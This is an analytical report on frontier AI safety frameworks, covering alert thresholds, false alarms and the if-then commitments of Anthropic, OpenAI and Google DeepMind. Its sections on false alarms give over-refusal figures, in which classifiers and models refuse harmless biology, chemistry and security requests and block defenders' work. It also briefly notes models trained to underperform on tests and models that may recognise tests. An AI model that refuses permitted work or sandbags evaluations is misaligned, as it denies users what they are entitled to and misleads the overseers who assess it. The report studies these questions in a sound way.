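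The 2025 version also had something close to an alert threshold for AI research. Anthropic set a checkpoint at the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. By the time a model reached it, the company aimed to have its stricter security in place or nearly so, and it would begin testing for the full capability threshold. The checkpoint is useful because it comes before the full threshold and is easier to test. But the policy's summary of it gave no success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it would succeed on about half of tasks that long, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that meets the checkpoint.

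### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". For each level, the company sets an alert threshold to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

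This definition covers the time between tests but does not explicitly include the time needed to build safeguards. An alert could meet it and still come only a few weeks before a model reached the critical level. The company says it may apply safeguards before that point, and may test more often or change the alert if fast progress makes its safety buffer too small. It does not give the size of the buffer, so outsiders cannot check whether it is large enough.

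An earlier version of the framework tied the alert more closely to particular tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as promising a set of early-warning evaluations "with a specific 'alert threshold'". In version 3.1, the alert "may draw on" test results, expert assessments and other information. The new wording allows for evidence that a single score would miss, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that a model has reached the threshold. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

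Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which mark abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. These levels have their own safeguards. They are easy to mistake for alert thresholds, but a model can reach one without being about to reach a critical level.

A model reaches the first critical level for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past. Nobody can confirm this until it has happened, so the level is at best a coincident indicator, and all the early warning has to come from the alert threshold.

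### The yellow and red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory

Chinese researchers have developed a similar scheme. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" that would show when an AI system was approaching a dangerous "red line". Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it stricter checks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built their July 2025 risk framework around the two lines.

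*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts 18 models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, while a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. For a red-zone model, they should suspend development, release or both.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most did cross the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. An alert threshold can therefore leave the same kind of uncertainty as a capability threshold. An alert that most models have already set off also gives little information about the next model.

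No one could calculate a safety margin from the scheme. The laboratory defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as threat scenarios that could lead to them, so the distance between the two can't be measured in doublings or points. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of a biological red line against "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework matches this red line with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. But a good textbook also lowers barriers a little, and the red line's wording does not specify how much is too much.

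*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapts the two lines to models that anyone can download. The team argues that the same ability should count as crossing a threshold earlier in such a model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can neither monitor those users nor withdraw the model.

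The margin formula leads to the same conclusion. A later test can still lead to better safeguards for a model that stays on the company's servers, but not for copies people have already downloaded, which outsiders can keep improving for years. The allowance for under-elicitation has to cover all of those improvements in advance. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own model before release, including by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, and to judge it by the most dangerous version they can make.

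### Thresholds that nobody can check

Developers describe the biological danger level in similar words. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks nearly all ask whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. But the frameworks do not say how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and they compare the model with different alternatives. These were four of the wordings in use in mid-2025:

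| Company | Amount of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | online resources of 2023 |
| Microsoft | "significantly lowers the barriers" | tools available now, including downloadable models |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | tools available in 2021 |

The result can depend on what a new model is compared with. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with the AI models already available, and 12% with the new model. The success rate with the new model is 2.4 times the rate with the 2021 tools, but only 1.2 times the rate with the available models.

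A moving comparison allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise success by a factor of 1.2 over the one before, no single step looks large, but together they raise it about sixfold. A fixed comparison avoids this, but it becomes less realistic as other tools improve and may put a careful company at a disadvantage. It seems best to report both comparisons.

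Anthropic's wording was easier to test than most because it also described the attackers, who had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. A developer could go further and name a success rate, as Anthropic did for some individual tests. If an exact number is wrong, other people can see that and argue for a better one.

### Benchmarks that run out

A threshold fixed to a benchmark score is clear when a developer writes it but can become useless within a year or two. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, illustrates the problem. It has a lower "pre-hazard" threshold that triggers closer testing and a higher "hazardous" threshold that requires safeguards. Developers define the pre-hazard threshold as scores on cheap benchmarks, set well below the scores of human experts and the leading models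 of early 2024.

One of the suggested benchmarks covers laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79% on it, GPT-4o scored 57.4% and o1-preview scored 73.1%. The score rose almost 16 points from one OpenAI model to the next, which left less than 6 points to the expert level. An alert at 75% would have been nearly useless, because the next model could easily have passed both the alert and the experts. METR's template avoids this by setting the alert much lower, but then every strong model sets it off. That is acceptable for a developer far behind the leaders, which only needs to know when to begin serious testing, but it does not help a leading developer tell strong models apart.

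A leading developer can define the alert threshold as an ability and switch to a new test when models begin to master the old one. To avoid a gap in the warning, the developer has to run both tests on the same models for a while. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a weaker model.

### Tuning to the test

A published threshold gives a developer a reason to keep its models' scores below it, either by training them to do badly on questions like those in the test or by putting little effort into elicitation. Both have the same effect in the margin formula as unintentional under-elicitation, but the size of the error is unknown and may grow as the model gets closer to the threshold.

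A developer can lower a score without cheating by removing dangerous material from the training data, since the model may then really lack the knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that such models resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers later train to refuse. Testers can distinguish missing knowledge from cheating by asking new questions and by fine-tuning the model to see whether the ability comes back.

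Keeping some of the test questions secret also helps. METR recommends that developers publish the scores below which they are confident that a model is safe, for private benchmarks as well as public ones. Outsiders then know which score triggers the alert, but the developer cannot train on the private questions if someone else keeps them.

### Changing a threshold as models approach it

Developers revise their frameworks often. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic went from version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now gives regular risk reports a central role.

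It can be hard to tell whether a new wording is stricter. In mid-2025, a model reached Google DeepMind's biological threshold if it could significantly help a "low-resourced actor", substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The 2026 version requires uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new wording covers more attackers, which suggests a lower threshold. But it also requires a judgment about expected harm, which gives the company more room to decide that a model has not reached the threshold.

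Raising an alert threshold reduces lead time. In the example with a 4-month doubling time, moving the alert from a quarter to half of the capability threshold cuts the notice from 8 months to 4. If the developer does this because a model has just set off the alert, it loses that time when it may need it. Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert after a model reaches it if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert was too low, but the company itself judges whether those conditions hold.

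Developers still have good reason to revise thresholds. The first ones were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and some were bound to be wrong. If growth is faster than the developer assumed, keeping the old alert threshold is the dangerous choice. In the next edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cited rapid progress as a reason to re-examine risk boundaries frequently. They relied on METR's original doubling time, and the current one strengthens their argument.

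New evidence can also justify raising a threshold. Laboratory trials may show that a model with a high test score helps attackers less than experts feared. Better defences can justify raising it too. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another that is better able to withstand attacks. For example, some biological knowledge would become less dangerous if companies that sell DNA screened every order.

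When a threshold is changed, the reason and the timing matter more than whether it goes up or down. A new trial or a better estimate of growth is a good reason to change it, but a model reaching the threshold is not evidence that the threshold was too low. Anthropic's 2023 policy put the steps in a sensible order. If a model set off a warning and the safeguards were not ready, the company had to pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it had to write new tests and update the policy before training continued.

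METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer to keep a public log with links to the old versions. A developer could also keep reporting results against the old threshold for one more generation of models, so that everyone can see whether a model passed only because the threshold changed.

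## The costs of false alarms and missed warnings

Lowering an alert threshold gives a developer more time to prepare, but harmless models then set off the alert more often. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm each one does and how bad it would be to miss a real danger.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. It sorts test results into four kinds. Flagging a dangerous model is a hit, and clearing one is a miss. Flagging a harmless model is a false alarm, and clearing one is a correct rejection. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless models it flags.

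Tests misclassify some models because the scores of dangerous and harmless models overlap. Suppose harmless models average 40 points on a test and dangerous ones 66, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm threshold of 53 points catches 90% of the dangerous models and flags 10% of the harmless ones. At 46 points it catches 98% but flags 27% of the harmless ones. At 60 points it flags only 2% of the harmless ones but catches just 73% of the dangerous ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both, testers need a test that separates the two groups more clearly.

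*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The small difference in toxin refusals could be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms could not, so Opus 4.8 was probably better at distinguishing toxins from harmless sequences, not just more permissive. The comparison is imperfect because a model can refuse without determining whether a sequence is hazardous.

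### When to act on a warning

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, and let C be the loss from acting when the model is harmless. Let M be the net loss from failing to act when the model is dangerous, which is the harm that acting would have prevented minus the loss that acting would have caused.

If the developer acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C, because the action is wasted only if the model is harmless. If it does not act, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

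p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models. So only about 32% of the flagged models (45 of 140) are dangerous, compared with about 0.6% of the unflagged ones (5 of 860).

The developer's best response to these probabilities depends on how M compares with C. In this table, "act" could mean delaying the model or adding strict safeguards.

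| M compared with C | Act if the chance of danger is above | No test result (5%) | After an alarm (32%) | After a clear result (0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Release | Release | Release |
| 10 times | 9% | Release | Act | Release |
| 100 times | 1% | Act | Act | Release |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |

If a missed warning is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act only when the test raises an alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should act by default and release the model only if the test finds no danger. These two rules lead to different decisions only when the test is late, broken or inconclusive, as tests of biological risk often have been. If a missed warning is 1,000 times as bad, even a test that finds no danger is not reassuring enough, and the developer needs a more sensitive one.

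The same ratio affects where to set the alarm. If M is 100 times C, lowering the alarm in the earlier example from 53 points to 46 prevents about four misses per 1,000 models and adds about 170 false alarms, so the total cost falls from about 580C to 370C. If M is only 10 times C, the same change raises the total cost from about 140C to 270C.

### What false alarms have cost AI developers and users

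A test can raise a false alarm about a model, and a safeguard can raise one about a single request. The two are connected because when a developer decides that a model is dangerous and puts filters on it, the filters also block some harmless questions. If the model was never dangerous, all the harm from that decision, including the blocked questions, counts towards C.

Developers can release a model sooner if they accept that its safeguards will block more legitimate questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A delay can also help competitors. An investor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)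 called it "quite a flex" when Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, before OpenAI's Astra model.

The best measurements of blocked requests come from Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, designed to prioritize safety, that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions.

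To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues capped the false-positive rate and then chose the settings that caught the most attacks within that cap. This method is practical, but it fixes the rate of false alarms regardless of M. A company that used it for every model would accept the same rate of false alarms whether a missed attack meant an embarrassing answer or an epidemic.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the next version in the background on real traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the improvement, because the paper's own comparison puts the previous generation at 0.073%. But red teamers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt, so the better test reduced both kinds of error,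 which moving a threshold can't do.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If only one query in a million is dangerous, nearly all of those refusals are false alarms.

False alarms became a bigger problem again when Anthropic broadened its safeguards for Fable 5. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios reported that some Fable 5.1 users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

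Some users can be badly affected even when the average is under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 handled the task itself and 17.6% when the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards did not necessarily cause the whole gap. These results also suggest that the safeguards make early warning harder, since outsiders who can use only the public version can no longer directly measure the underlying model's abilities.

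Defenders are among those who lose most when safeguards block legitimate work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of security teams, which may have to respond to an attack in real time while their attackers use AI without restrictions.

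techtipsy adds that criminals can simply use downloadable models with the refusals removed. If those models are about as capable, this weakens the case for blocking on both sides of the rule. C is high because the filter hampers defenders, and M is low because the filter denies attackers little. If the blocked model is much stronger than anything attackers can download, M may still be large.

Safeguards also take people's time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that outsiders spent over 3,000 hours attacking the 2025 prototype, and the 2026 system took about 1,700 more. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in bounties for the attacks on the prototype. According to Karnofsky, people in many Anthropic departments had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, deal with complaints and rule on requests for exemptions. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

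The loss of credibility is harder to measure. Fable 5 originally had safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models, and users could not see when the safeguards were active. Fortune (2026) reports a backlash from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic made the safeguards visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The secrecy probably did at least as much damage as the false alarms, but ordinary false alarms can also drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

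### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

If people stop believing warnings after a few false ones, each false alarm also makes later misses more likely, so C is larger than it looks. Karnofsky's worry that a lone pause would look alarmist is one version of this.

Most of the evidence on this effect comes from weather warnings. As Trainor and colleagues (2015) explain, the US National Weather Service tracks how many tornadoes it detects, how many it misses, and its false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. People who receive warnings experience this ratio, which is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is only 10%, but 95 of the 140 alarms are false, so the false-alarm ratio is 68%.

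The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

These are large effects, but the study is observational. It compares casualties and does not measure how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistical model missed. Some forecasters still found the study convincing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster from Birmingham who was sure that false alarms had killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings there had been false. Forecasters have since issued fewer false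 warnings, and in exchange they miss more storms.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in an experiment. Students decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. C was therefore $1,000 and M was $4,000, so the rule recommends salting when the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A computerized aid advised the students, but it used a different threshold for each group:

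| Aid advised salting at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The 20% threshold led to the lowest overall losses, as the rule predicts, even though nearly two thirds of its warnings were false.

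The students behaved roughly as cry-wolf researchers expected, but only at the extremes. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that with nine more false alarms than at the 20% threshold, they followed the advice less and trusted it less, an effect the researchers considered moderate. Average trust was 2.3 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.6 at the 20% threshold. Very few false alarms also led to worse decisions, probably because the aid then missed most of the freezes. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance or decision quality.

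The false-alarm ratio rose only from 64% to 68% between the two lowest thresholds. The bigger change was that the aid began to recommend salting on almost every night. The students may have ignored it partly because advice that is nearly always the same contains little information.

Telling the students the probability of freezing worked better than changing the threshold and improved both compliance and decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from another experimental game. Flat recommendations were less effective than probabilities because their false certainty made them vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining the two gave most of the benefits of each, but explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation did not replace giving the figures.

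Other field studies have found little or no cry-wolf effect. Dow and Cutter (1998) found no clear sign of it in responses to hurricanes, and neither did Schultz and colleagues (2010) for tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues found mixed results. Some researchers think people tolerate false alarms if they understand what caused them. The effect therefore seems real in some settings, but it does not hold for warnings in general.

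It is hard to say how much of this applies to warnings about AI models. People usually learn within hours whether a tornado came, but if a developer adds safeguards and no disaster follows, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless. They may count successful warnings as false alarms, so an AI developer could lose credibility even with an accurate test. Warnings about AI models are also far less common than tornado warnings, and their main audience is officials and competitors, who have their own reasons to believe or dismiss them.

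Blocked requests are a closer match because they are frequent and users usually know at once that their own question was harmless. These users are likely to switch to another model, as some of the customers Axios mentioned wanted to do.

The finding about probabilities probably applies best to AI. If a developer announces that a model is dangerous and nothing happens, people will conclude that the developer was wrong, whereas one uneventful release does not contradict an announced 32% chance of danger. The developer would need to explain how it reached the number, and for most AI risks the number would be very rough.

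### When nobody knows the probabilities or the losses

A fair objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows p, C or M for a new AI model. Developers have hardly any models they know to be dangerous, so a sensitivity of 90% is mostly a guess.

The right decision also depends on the base rate, the share of new models that are dangerous. If the base rate is 1%, a model that sets off an alarm on the same test has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. That is slightly too low to act on if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate is 20%, a model that passes the test still has an almost 3% chance of being dangerous, which is too high to release it if a miss is 100 times as bad.

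M is the least certain of all, because it depends on disasters that have not happened. Treating it as unlimited is a mistake, because the threshold would then be zero and people would have to act against every conceivable danger, even though acting has dangers of its own. Filters that block biology questions may slow medical research, and needless precautions can injure people directly, as the US swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did.

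Rough numbers can be enough for a decision. In the worked example, acting on alarms and releasing after clear results is the best policy whenever M is between about 2 and 171 times C. Two people's estimates of the losses could differ by a factor of 50 and still lead to the same decision. They would need to settle the disagreement only if their estimates fell on different sides of one of those limits, or if there was no usable test result.

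Developers can also choose responses that waste less if the alarm is false. Suppose that delaying a model wastes 10 units if the model is harmless and avoids a net loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Releasing it with a classifier wastes 1 unit if it is harmless and avoids a net loss of 80 if it is dangerous. Considered alone, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 9%, and the classifier if it is above about 1%. But if the classifier is available, choosing the delay instead wastes 9 more units if the model is harmless and avoids only 20 more if it is dangerous, so the delay is worthwhile only above 31%. With the probabilities from the worked example, the developer should use the classifier even before testing, and an alarm only just justifies a delay.

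When a response that causes little disruption is available, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence, but disruptive responses such as a pause should then require stronger evidence than they otherwise would.

Closer testing often takes fewer resources than other responses. If a second test is equally accurate and makes independent errors, a second alarm raises the chance of danger from 32% to about 81%, and a clear result lowers it to about 5%. Independence is a strong assumption, because two tests that use the same poor prompts may make the same mistakes.

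Anthropic's classifiers use this approach for individual requests. In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a first check that uses very little computing sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, and the system refuses only about one in 110 of those queries. The developer can make the first check very sensitive because a false alarm there uses only a little more computing and no user notices it.

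Fable 5 also has a graded response. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model usually answers it and the user gets a notice, so a false alarm makes the answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it. Anthropic still blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It also gives approved security teams and biologists versions with fewer restrictions, which lowers C for the people false alarms would otherwise hurt most. Techtipsy found that the application process can cancel much of that benefit.

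Graded responses have limits. A small burden becomes large if it falls on millions of people, and a response is reversible only if the developer later reviews it. Filters on customers' requests also don't protect against a model that is dangerous during training or inside the company. M is larger for a downloadable model because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

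## How safety frameworks turn findings into commitments

Companies write if-then commitments into safety frameworks to settle their response to a finding before a launch is at stake. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. How much these commitments bind a company depends on details that are easy to miss.

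### The parts of an if-then commitment

"If a model becomes dangerous, we will make it safe" commits a company to almost nothing. A promise that outsiders can check needs six parts:

- The trigger is the finding that activates the promise, such as a model's ability to help novices make a known biological weapon.
- The standard of evidence sets how sure the company must be. It may have to act when it cannot rule the ability out, or only once it has shown that the ability exists.
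- A named person or body decides whether the model has met the trigger.
- The required response is what the company must then do, for example add filters, withhold the model or stop training.
- The deadline may be a date or a stage, such as "before release".
- The lapse conditions are the circumstances in which the promise no longer holds.

One weak part can make a whole commitment ineffective. Suppose a company promises to stop training within a day if a model can automate its research, but sets no standard for judging whether the model can and leaves that decision to the chief executive. The response is strict, but the company decides whether it ever has to stop. Setting a precise test score as the trigger is just as ineffective if the company only promises to "consider further measures" when a model reaches it.

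The standard of evidence matters most for dangers that are hard to test. The unclear results for Claude Opus 4 were enough to trigger stricter safeguards only because Anthropic's 2025 policy did not require proof of danger.

### The three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, was still current in early December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is at version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully.

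| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds: known biological or chemical weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with an alert threshold before each |
| Standard of evidence | A written argument that weighs all the evidence, with no fixed tests | Preset test scores plus overall judgment | Test results, expert assessments and other information |
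| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| Required response | Keep current safeguards against biological and chemical misuse; carry out further plans for other risks | High: safeguards, mostly before release. Critical: halt development until standards exist | A response plan at the alert; an approved safety case before broad release |
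| Deadline | A risk report every three to six months | Before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Before broad release |
| Lapse conditions | A duty to delay ends if the company no longer has a clear lead | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The company may change an alert if risks stay acceptable |

OpenAI's response at the Critical level is the strictest on paper. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and the framework sets no minimum for how demanding it must be. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes.

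The High level has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, supports the general direction of the framework's safeguards against misuse but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI's Critical trigger for AI research has two versions, a leading indicator and a lagging one. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, it would already have made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The early warning therefore has to come from the leading indicator, which is harder to test because people can disagree about what counts as a superhuman scientist.

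Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research also has two versions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

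The word "expects" lets Anthropic act before the acceleration shows up in its data. In a securities filing in November 2026, the company announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. But a change in July had narrowed the trigger. It no longer covers a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall rate of progress stays the same because something else is slowing it. Anthropic's reason is that progress might continue at that rate. If the other obstacle disappeared, however, progress could speed up suddenly without having set off the trigger beforehand.

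Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. An internal body must approve it before the company can deploy a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that its assessments include an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The 2026 version of the framework introduced a governance section, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin.

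All three companies judge their own models. They had a defensible reason to move away from fixed tests. Anthropic explains that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance, and that preset tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. But without fixed tests, an outsider can no longer work out from a test score what a company has to do.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

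Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

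Version 3.0 replaced this with two sets of measures. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second is what it thinks every leading developer should do, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

Anthropic's commitments on known biological and chemical weapons are close to what it recommends for the industry. It promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards and expects to meet the recommended standard. Its commitments fall furthest short of its recommendations on automated research, where the danger could be greatest. There it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not misuse or steal the model, and that even the developer's own chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and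 analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests had left biological risk in a "zone of ambiguity", which weakened the public case for action by others.
- Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models.

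To illustrate the last reason, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND considered its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old promise in name by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

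The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on. One goal was to build a system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal in October 2026. A goal like this has a date and a measurable result, which many if-then commitments lack. But no test result triggers it, and the company does not have to hold back a model if it misses the goal.

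Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the risk remaining after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. The August 2026 Risk Report divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers who disagree with the conclusion can identify the claim they reject. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

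The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers then get a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to publish their comments. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review at other times.

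The reviewers can disagree in public, but they cannot block a release.

### The dispute over binding commitments

Supporters of fixed promises argue that nothing else withstands commercial pressure. A company is most tempted to reinterpret its policy when it has a valuable model ready and a rival is about to release one. The promise is meant to bind the company in that situation, and it can't do so if the company can replace it with a judgment about costs and benefits.

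On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required the company to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from many people using a jailbreak than from one of the few employees able to steal the model. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

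Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, argues that rigid promises distort a company's work and encourage it to comply only with their wording. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy offers some support. The policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic admitted that one round finished three days late because staff were trying to draw out the model's abilities better. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. A team could therefore have met the requirement by running a worse test on time. The company later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had favored frequent tests over good ones.

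But Anthropic also credits the old policy with making it build stronger safeguards. It developed its classifiers partly because it had promised not to release certain models without them. A fixed promise seems to have worked well when the company knew what to build and could build it.

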